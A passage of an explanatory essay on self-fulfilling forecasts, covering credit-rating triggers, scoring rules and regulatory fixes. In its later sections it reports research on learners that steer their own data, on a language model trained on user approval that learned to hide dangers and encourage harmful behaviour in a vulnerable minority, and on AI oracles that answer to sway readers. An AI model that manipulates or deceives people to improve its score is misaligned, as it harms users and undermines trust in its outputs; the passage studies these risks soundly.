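- Debt has no effect of its own, and the default rate is 0.8 times the forecast.

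The three worlds differ only in what would happen if the lender changed its model. In a simulation based on US census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues trained a program on 200,000 such records. The program attributed the outcome entirely to the forecasts. When a different model made the forecasts, the program did worse than one trained without forecasts.

They also found three conditions under which records can reveal the effect:

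- **Randomness.** If the same facts sometimes lead to different forecasts, the lender can compare the results directly. In the simulations a small amount of noise was enough. Some institutions add noise to protect privacy, but regulation stops lenders from setting interest rates at random.
- **Overparameterisation.** Here this means that the model is more complicated than the direct link between facts and outcomes. Suppose the lender's model forecasts 0.5x + 0.1x². The default rate is then 0.4x + 0.02x². If the lender knows that debt by itself acts in a straight line, the curve must come from the forecasts, and dividing 0.02 by 0.1 gives their true effect, 0.2.
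- **Discrete outputs.** If a model publishes a few categories, as a rating agency does, two nearly identical companies can get different forecasts. A sudden jump in defaults between them must then come from the forecast.

The last two conditions depend on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the records. If debt had a nonlinear effect of its own, the lender in the second example would wrongly attribute that effect to the forecasts. All three conditions also require that someone kept the forecasts, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that public datasets rarely include them.

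When a consumer always responds the same way to a given forecast, the effect appears at full strength, which is why 59 companies can replace 3,830. A deterministic model has the opposite effect, because forecasts that never vary leave the forecaster with nothing to compare. Randomness in the consumer's response can also be used to identify the effect of its action, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out, but only by someone who can see which action followed each forecast.

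A forecaster can also be accurate for years without noticing that it has any influence. An agency that has settled on a 30% default forecast for companies with a collateral clause will see 30% of them default. Perdomo observes that such a forecaster can seem to be simply a great predictor with no effect on the data. The agency would have to publish a lower forecast to discover its influence, and it has no reason to do so when its forecasts already match the outcomes.

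### Companies on either side of the trigger

When a consumer responds to a forecast at a fixed trigger, two nearly identical forecasts on either side of the trigger lead to very different actions. The forecaster can compare the outcomes that follow, even if its model is deterministic and its forecasts are continuous.

Suppose an agency rates 10,000 companies without allowing for the clause, and its forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 40%. Handing over cash raises a company's chance of default by 20 percentage points, so the chance jumps from about 20% to about 40% at the trigger. The agency needs 79 companies on each side to detect this jump. With 250 companies for every percentage point, it has enough within a third of a point of the trigger, where the two groups would be almost equally risky without the clause.

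If the consumer reacted only one time in ten, the jump would be two points, and the agency would need about 6,500 companies on each side of the trigger to detect it. It has only 5,000, and most of those would be far from the trigger, with underlying risks so different that a two-point jump would be hard to see.

The two cut-offs described earlier show the same contrast. Software applied the 620 credit-score cut-off to US mortgages, and researchers found a clear jump in defaults. Wisconsin's schools could ignore the dropout warnings, and researchers could not tell whether a high-risk label had any effect. The mortgage researchers also had far more data, so the more reliable response explains only part of the difference. A lender that saw the jump in defaults could easily misread it, because the jump came mainly from a change in who got a loan.

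Comparing companies at the trigger lets the agency learn only about companies near it. A company with a 5% chance of default might hand over the cash with little difficulty. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore advise a forecaster to change its model in small steps and observe the results, instead of relying on old records to predict the effect of a large change. A forecaster that followed this advice would gradually learn how much influence it has.

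### How much influence there is to find

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of how much a firm could change the people it makes predictions about. For each action f the firm could take, such as using a new model, the measure compares each participant's current data, z(u), with what the data would be after the action, z_f(u). Performative power is the average size of this change across participants, for the action that makes the average largest.

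For the agency, the participants are companies, and the data could be their chances of default. If every company had the collateral clause, the agency's power would be at least 20 points. If 2% of companies had the clause and the agency's forecasts affected no others, its power would be 0.4 points.

The measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound on performative power. If a regulator found that a new model had raised defaults by 0.3 points, it would know that the agency's power was at least that large, even without understanding the rest of the market. But performative power describes what a firm could do, whether or not the firm knows how to do it.

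An effect that is small on average can be large for a few participants, and a forecaster needs much less data to detect it if it can identify them. If 2% of companies have the clause and the agency can't tell which, it needs about 90,000 companies in each half to detect the 0.4-point effect. If it can tell, it needs only 59 companies with the clause in each half, which it would find among about 5,900 companies in total. The objection that few cases lie near a trigger is therefore much stronger against a forecaster that can't recognise those cases. Most of the triggers in Moody's survey were missing from public filings, so an outside forecaster would not know about them unless it could infer them from other facts.

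### Consumers that adapt and rivals that trade first

A consumer can change its rule before the forecaster has learned it. A trading firm can rewrite its program overnight, while a loan clause usually stays in place for years. Whether the forecaster can learn a rule depends on how many cases it sees before the rule changes. A publisher whose news reaches a program hundreds of times a day could learn a rule that lasts a week, but a rating agency might never learn a clause that lasts five years.

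Adaptation also depends on what the consumer notices. Traders who judge a publisher by its past accuracy, as RavenPack's subscribers seem to have done, will eventually abandon one whose forecasts fail because it published them, but they have no reason to abandon one whose forecasts come true for the same reason.

If everyone knows that a forecast above some level will force banks to sell, rival traders can sell first. This may remove the forecaster's profit from predicting the sale, but not necessarily the effect on prices. For example, traders' profits from US economic releases shrank after 2011, while prices continued to respond to the releases within a fraction of a second. When traders act before publication, however, part of the price change also occurs before then, as it did with bonds about to be downgraded to junk. A forecaster that compares prices just before and just after publication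 would then underestimate its influence.

Short-lived mistakes are easier for rivals to correct. The price moves that followed RavenPack's false relevance scores mostly disappeared within two minutes, so they could hardly have affected a forecast of the next day's price. But trading cannot reverse a collateral call, because the company no longer has the cash it handed over, whatever other people expected.

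### Whether accuracy rewards influence

A forecaster that has learned how its forecasts affect outcomes still needs an incentive to use that influence, and scoring it for accuracy can provide one. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not honest, even if only one forecast is self-consistent.

Suppose a company's chance of default is 10% plus half of the published forecast. The self-consistent forecast is 20%, and its expected squared error is 0.16. For any forecast p, the expected squared error is 0.10 + 0.3p, so the forecaster gets the best score by publishing 0%. The company's actual chance of default is then 10%, so the forecast is wrong, but publishing it has made the outcome easier to predict. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than five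 or ten percentage points.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise found that the usual scoring rules, which reward honesty when forecasts have no influence, can reward manipulation when they do. Forecasting each action separately doesn't always prevent this. Boeken and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster gains by steering its reader to the worse of two actions, as the trader did in the earlier choice between solar and wind power.

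Whether a forecaster exploits such a score depends on how it learns. In the default example, a forecaster that starts at 0% and keeps publishing the latest default rate moves to 10%, 15%, 17.5% and so on towards 20%. It doesn't learn that 0% scored better, because it treats each result as a fact about the world instead of a consequence of its forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several common methods, including repeated retraining and gradient descent, lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or close to it. In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the models that retraining settles on "stable" and distinguish them from "optimal" models, which have the lowest error after people have reacted to them.

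The reward for anticipating an influence can also be so small that it hardly stands out among other ways to improve a forecaster's score. The earlier lender's forecasts affect the default rate with a strength of 0.2, so changing a forecast by ten points changes the default rate by two. Ignoring this effect adds 0.0004 to the lender's expected squared error, while the unavoidable error at a default rate of 10% is 0.09.

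### Experiments on learners that can change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods lead a program to make its own data easier to predict. They call an incentive present if acting on it would improve the program's score, and revealed if the training method would lead a program with enough ability and experience to act on it. A program pursues the incentive if it does act on it.

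In the first test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the error on the first number in the next. The program's influence is about as easy to learn as it could be, because crossing a fixed threshold always has the same effect one round later.

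Programs given ordinary training almost never pursued the incentive. This training adjusts a program after each error to reduce that same error, but easier data lowers the error only in the next round. The result changed when Krueger and colleagues kept the same scoring rule but added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A copy that happened to predict more than 0.5 had easier data, so it scored better and was more likely to be copied. With large populations, the programs often pursued the incentive and so failed the test.

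The second test was a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the program to value only the current reward, so it should always have defected. The program learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and in three out of five runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time. When a program mostly repeats its last move, its cooperation usually follows earlier cooperation, which earns more than cooperating after a defection. The program therefore overestimated the benefit of cooperating now. A learner can apparently act on its future influence by mistake, even when its designers have tried to make it value only immediate reward.

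Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site whose recommendations make users more interested in the topics they are shown. Population-based training improved the site's predictions faster and changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only with programs that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which suggests that weaker learners didn't find the incentive to influence users. Rotating the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that each program's influence benefited its successor instead of itself, nearly eliminated the problem in the two small tests but did not work on the simulated news site.

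Language models have since learned to find a responsive minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the model higher later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and more users tried the harmful activity.

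In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their personality and encouraged only them, while giving the others appropriate advice. This weakens the objection that a model can't learn to exert influence if it has the chance in only a few cases. But the descriptions made these users fairly easy to identify, whereas many rating triggers are secret. Williams and colleagues also rewarded the model for approval, not accuracy, and designed the simulated users to respond to manipulation. The experiment is evidence that a model can learn whom to influence, but it doesn't show whether a model would learn this from a reward for accurate forecasts.

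### Past questions and live ones

Most AI forecasting systems train on events that have already happened. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used 5,120 questions about events from 2024 and 2025 and gave the model only news published before each question's cut-off date. Training reduced the model's squared error on separate questions from the forecasting site Metaculus by 27%. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket to train a model to search for its own evidence. *AlphaBet* (2026) also used resolved questions.

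When a model trains on historical data, its forecasts can't change the outcomes, so it can't earn a better score by steering events. It can still learn that forecasts have consequences, for example by training on accounts of what downgrades set off at Enron and AIG. Historical training doesn't reward the model for using this knowledge, but doesn't remove it either. Krueger and colleagues warn that hiding an incentive by training offline can be fragile if developers don't understand what might reveal it later.

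*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on events that had not yet happened. Every evening at 20:00, the system asked a model 500 questions about the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature would be between 84 and 85°F. At 20:30 the next evening, it looked up the answers and used the squared errors to update the model. It discarded the questions that had no available answer, about 36% of the total. Three small open models generally became more accurate over eight days of training. According to Han and colleagues, UniPat AI's Echo system also runs on live questions, but it rewards the quality of the model's process, not the outcome.

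FutureWorld shows how quickly live training could collect evidence of influence. The system gets about 320 usable answers a day. If one question in a hundred concerned a company with the collateral clause, and the forecasts reached the people who apply it, the system would see the 118 companies needed for the comparison in about 37 days. If the consumer reacted only one time in ten, it would need more than six years. But Han and colleagues describe no contract or program that acts on these forecasts, and forecasts can't affect some of the outcomes, such as the temperature in Dallas. The one-day limit also excludes slow effects, such as a default months after a downgrade.

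Even if someone acted on the forecasts, FutureWorld's training method would not reward steering in a simple way. The model makes four forecasts for each question, and the method reinforces those that score better than the average of the four. Suppose it forecasts a company's chance of default at 15%, 18%, 21% and 25%, and publishes 21%. The collateral call raises the chance to 30%, so the forecast of 25% has the best expected score. If it had published 18%, the chance would have been 10%, and the forecast of 15% would have had the best expected score. Either way, training moves the model towards a self-consistent forecast. Publishing one number rather than the other may make the outcome easier to predict, but this helps all four forecasts equally, so comparing them with their average cancels out the benefit. Turtel and colleagues used the same kind of comparison on past events.

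This protection disappears if each forecast has its own outcome. A company might use one version of its model for a month, another for the next month, and keep the version with the better record. If the second version's forecasts had made events more predictable, the company would choose it partly for that reason, as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Han and colleagues avoided this when comparing their daily versions by giving them all the same 500 questions on the same day.

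Turtel and colleagues say they are exploring feedback from models in use, but their study did not test it. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists methods for handling feedback between forecasts in use and their outcomes as a need for future research. A direct test would publish randomly varied forecasts to a consumer that responds automatically when a forecast crosses a known threshold. It would then train one model on the resulting outcomes and another on outcomes that no forecast could change, and compare how often each model's forecasts crossed the threshold.

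## Ways to slow or loosen the link

Anyone who wants a forecast to do less harm can change how the publisher releases it, what triggers a response, which rules rely on the forecast, or what happens after the trigger. Most measures that block a false warning also slow the response to a true one.

### Changing what the publisher gains

Releasing a forecast to everyone at once stops some readers from trading on it before others have it, but every program still acts on the same number. When the US Department of Agriculture ended reporters' early access to its crop reports in 2018, volatility and fast trading around the reports did not change significantly. Simultaneous release is fairer to slower traders, but it does not protect a borrower whose contracts contain a rating trigger.

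A more ambitious proposal changes how the forecaster is scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions. A capable oracle might choose answers for their effect on readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore hide a small random share of its answers from everyone and score only those:

reward = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the forecast, F is the outcome, and S is a scoring rule that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence. I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people see it. A hidden answer can't affect F, so the oracle does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. The draw that sets I has to come after the oracle answers, and the oracle must not be able to predict it. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post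 by Wei Dai, describes the method as ordinary training on randomly chosen cases.

Scoring an agency only on hidden forecasts removes its reward for setting off a trigger but leaves the trigger in place. The earlier company had a 50% chance of default, which rose to 95% if a forecast of 60% or more set off a cash call. An agency scored on published forecasts did better by setting off the call and pushing the company toward default. If it were scored only on hidden forecasts, it would say 50%, and the company would keep its cash. But if the chance of default without the call were 61%, the agency would say 61% and set off the call.

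Forecasts scored this way can also be wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. These profits ranged from 0 to 25 when the forecast was hidden. When the forecast was public, a company earned 70% of its hidden-forecast profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned the hidden profits almost perfectly, so it would forecast 25 for the best company, which would then earn 32.5. A public forecast of 43.75 would have matched the company's resulting profit.

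Such errors can be welcome in a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. Under the rescue clause, which allowed no self-consistent forecast, the agency would publish 30%, the parent company would then help, and the chance of default would fall to 10%.

The method has several costs:

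- **Little feedback.** A system that gets 320 usable answers a day and hides 1% of its forecasts would learn from about three cases a day.
- **Fewer usable questions.** An oracle can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden.
- **Other forecasters.** If two rating agencies each hid 5% of their ratings independently, the second would still publish in 95% of the cases that the first had hidden. A commenter on Wei Dai's post warns that oracles could then learn from each other's influence. The agencies would have to hide the same ratings.

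Contracts also pose a difficulty, because a clause that depends on a rating cannot work without one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only in the system's model of the world. Real answers then don't have to be hidden, but the forecasts are only as good as the model. Wei Dai also notes that training may produce a system with a different goal from the one its designers scored.

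Another approach keeps every forecast public and removes the part of the score that rewards steering. If the forecast is p and the resulting chance of default is q, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A forecaster can reduce the second term by making the outcome more predictable. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring forecasters only on an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the resulting probabilities. For two similar companies with the same published forecast, (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages out to (p − q)², where each y is 1 if that company defaults and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier example, a company's chance of default was 10% plus half the forecast, and the dishonest forecast of 0% had the best squared error. Under the proposed score, that forecast has an expected penalty of 0.01, compared with zero for the honest forecast of 20%.

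This works only if the two companies' defaults are independent, and a recession could cause both to default. Also, when two forecasts are self-consistent, both have a penalty of zero, so the agency has no reason to choose the one under which the company avoids default.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring two forecasters against each other on their predictions of what each possible action would lead to. If both know the same facts and one is honest, the other gains nothing by steering the reader towards a more predictable action, because that helps its rival just as much. In toy experiments, models trained this way did not learn to steer. But competition over a single rating can be harmful. In Manso's model, if two agencies compete on accuracy and the contract uses the lower rating, only the tougher outcome remains possible.

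### Softer triggers

A lender can replace a single threshold with a sliding scale. Suppose a full cash call adds 20 percentage points to a company's chance of default. Under one contract, the lender calls for the full amount when the forecast chance of default reaches 20%. Under another, it calls for nothing at 10%, the full amount at 50% and a proportionate amount in between.

| Chance of default without a call | Lowest correct forecast, single trigger | Correct forecast, gradual clause |
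|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 15% | 20% |
| 19% | 19% | 28% |
| 21% | 41% | 32% |
| 25% | 45% | 40% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% |

With the gradual clause, a rise in underlying risk from 19% to 21% raises the correct forecast by four points instead of 22. Each company also has only one correct forecast, so an agency can't bring about the worse of two outcomes. But companies at 15% and 19%, which would have kept all their cash under the single trigger, are now more likely to default. The gradual clause also removes the sudden jump in defaults that would let a forecaster or regulator measure the clause's effect.

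Real contracts use a few large steps. According to Moody's, the telephone company WorldCom sold its customers' unpaid bills under a $2 billion programme that had two steps. A rating below Baa2 or BBB required WorldCom to set up a reserve, and one below Baa3 or BBB- ended the sales. Such steps give a company time to prepare only if its rating falls slowly. In a single day, AIG's ratings fell through both of the steps in its published estimate.

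Averaging protects against a single bad reading. Suppose a clause with a 20% trigger uses the average of the last four monthly forecasts, and they have all been 10%. One mistaken forecast of 40% raises the average to only 17.5%, which doesn't trigger the clause. But if the company's true risk jumps to 26% and stays there, the average goes to 14%, then 18%, then 22%. The clause takes effect two months later than it would have without averaging, which is far too late for a company in AIG's position, with cash for days or weeks.

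Rating agencies also smooth their ratings, which can make sudden drops worse. The International Monetary Fund argued in *Reducing Role of Credit Ratings Would Aid Markets* that agencies could soften the effects of downgrades by dropping rules that delay them. If a company weakens by one notch every two months and the agency waits six months to act, it may have to cut the rating by three notches, which can trigger several clauses at once.

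Some borrowers have removed triggers from their contracts. In 2002 Moody's reported that the energy companies Dynegy, El Paso and Williams had refinanced debt, or were doing so, to remove the most serious ones. After checking their contracts for Moody's survey, some other companies introduced controls on agreeing to new triggers.

Northern Border Partners decided that ending the conflict between its buy-back clause and its bank agreement would cost too much, because it would have had to renegotiate or refinance the bank loan.

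Lenders who give up a trigger can ask for other protection, such as the "material adverse change" clause found in many loan agreements. This clause can let lenders cut off credit if the borrower's position worsens seriously. A rating agency can't set it off by itself, because the lenders have to judge whether the change is serious enough. But borrowers can't be sure what lenders will decide, and Moody's warned that these clauses can also cut off cash abruptly when a company most needs it.

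### Rules that no longer mention ratings

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial regulators and central banks. In its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010), it asked them to remove credit ratings from laws and regulations wherever possible, but only once a safe replacement was available. For private contracts, it advised traders and clearing houses not to use rating changes as automatic triggers for large collateral calls. According to the FSB, leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed the principles that November.

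In the US, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. The SEC's *Statement on Removing References of Credit Ratings from Regulation M* reports that the regulator finished five of its six sets of changes between 2011 and 2015 and the last in June 2023. The last set changed Regulation M, which restricts firms that are selling a new issue of a security from buying it at the same time. Bonds rated investment-grade used to be exempt, but the exemption for ordinary bonds now depends on whether the issuer's probability of default is below a threshold.

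The trigger remains, but it depends on a different forecast. SEC commissioner Lizarraga (2023) said that the new standard relied on credit risk models and was designed to minimise evasion and manipulation. A rating agency's committee can no longer change a bond's status under this rule. But if firms use similar models and the same market data, their estimates may cross the threshold at the same time.

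Bank regulation may also be moving back towards a threshold. The current US standardised approach gives all loans to companies the same 100% risk weight, so a downgrade doesn't change the capital a bank must hold, but a loan to a strong company needs as much capital as a loan to a weak one. Regulators proposed reforms on 19 March, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). The largest banks would apply a 65% weight to companies assessed as investment grade, which make up about 53% of their corporate exposures, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*.

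If a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its weighted assets, a $100 million loan would require $5.2 million of capital at the 65% weight and $8 million at 100%. The requirement would therefore rise by more than half if the borrower lost investment-grade status, even under a rule that does not refer to rating agencies.

Insurance has changed least, because the states regulate it and Congress's order applied only to federal agencies. In a white paper, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2026), through which state regulators work together, admits to "blind reliance" on the tables that rating agencies supply for converting their ratings into NAIC grades. In 2024, the grades of more than 152,000 securities were based on agencies' ratings. The paper proposed a system for checking the agencies, but the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records that a working group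 ordered a revised version in August after receiving comments.

The NAIC has also given its staff the power to challenge individual ratings. According to the rating agency KBRA, the NAIC passed this change in August 2024, but its planned January 2026 start was delayed. NAIC committee minutes mention a report that the power is operational. Staff can therefore stop a misleading rating from determining an insurer's capital, but they first have to find it among a very large number of securities.

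Private contracts have also kept their triggers, since the US law covers federal regulations, not loan agreements.

### Buffers, checks and halts

A margin buffer leaves the forecast and the trigger unchanged but reduces the cash that a trader must suddenly find. The FSB recommends setting initial margins "through the cycle", or high enough in calm markets that they need not jump in a crisis. Under the earlier VaR formula, a position of $1,000 million needs $23.3 million of margin when daily volatility is 1%, and $35 million when it is 1.5%. A clearing house that always required $35 million would not need to raise its margin when volatility rose to 1.5%. Traders would have to tie up an extra $11.7 million in quiet times, however, and margin would still have to rise if volatility reached 2%.

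Balson and Rausser prefer margins that rise and fall with measured risk, because an early increase gives a firm a reason to reduce its position. A constant margin doesn't, and the FSB's approach relies instead on frequent payments for actual price changes to give firms that reason. Either approach would have made AIG post initial margin on its swaps, whereas its contracts required collateral only after the insured securities had lost value.

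Human confirmation and source checks work best when the action can wait. A trading firm that asks a person to confirm every headline gives up the first few seconds, when faster rivals trade. Some firms accepted a delay during the AP hoax, when their software looked for a second source. But a second source helps only if it is independent. Reuters, for example, was citing CNBC when it repeated the false tariff report of April 2025.

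Trading halts give everyone time to check. US exchanges stop share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 pm, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020. The index closed more than 7% down on three of those days but never fell as much as 13%. The halts may have calmed investors, or the selling may have been about to slow anyway.

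Halts can also bring selling forward. A fund that has to sell by the end of the day will sell sooner if it expects the market to close early, and its sales make the closure more likely. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the rest of the day if the fall reached 7%. Trading closed early on 4 January, the rule's first day. On 7 January it closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended the rule.

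Only two percentage points separated the threshold for the halt from the threshold for the closure, so investors had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. A wider gap would have weakened the incentive to rush. China's experience is not clear evidence that halts cause selling, however, because the currency was also falling and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire.

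Planned pauses around official releases seem less risky, since everyone knows when trading will resume. When the Chicago Board of Trade stopped pausing for crop reports, prices swung more in the first minutes but followed a similar path afterwards. But a halt does little about the triggers. A bank that has exceeded its VaR limit will still be over it when trading resumes, and a company facing a collateral call can't raise cash by selling shares while the market is closed.

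### The case for keeping the response automatic

An automatic rule can take effect before the people involved agree that there is a problem. Balson and Rausser estimate that a VaR-based rule would have required about $7.7 billion from AIG by February 2007, when AIG could still have sold or hedged its positions cheaply. More than six months later, its trading partners had called for only $1.8 billion. At the widest point, their calls fell more than $20 billion short of the losses implied by a market index.

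Those amounts are rough because the index covered only about half of the portfolio. Balson and Rausser used AIG's own valuations to extend it to older securities. Prices in the crisis may also have been too low. But the banks' calls depended on valuations that AIG could dispute, and the disputes took time.

The same argument applies to aid. In 2020, cash reached flood victims in Bangladesh before the flood peaked because the fund had already agreed to pay. Each extra check would have used up some of the week to spare.

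Fixed rules also limit favouritism. Herpfer and Maturana's results suggest that rating agencies are more lenient with clients when a downgrade would cost them more, and lenders that can waive a clause could likewise do so for their best customers. Replacing agencies' ratings with banks' own assessments doesn't solve this. The FSB warned that banks might rate their investments too favourably, and told supervisors to watch for it. Balson and Rausser add that subjective judgments would make margin calls harder to predict.

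The strength of these arguments depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A flood payment made by mistake still helps a poor household, and a borrower can recover from a few months of slightly higher interest. But being forced to repay a large loan early can destroy a company before anyone corrects the forecast. A contract could therefore raise the interest rate automatically but require a vote of all the lenders before any of them could demand early repayment. The vote would take time, but no lender would need to rush to demand its money before the others did.
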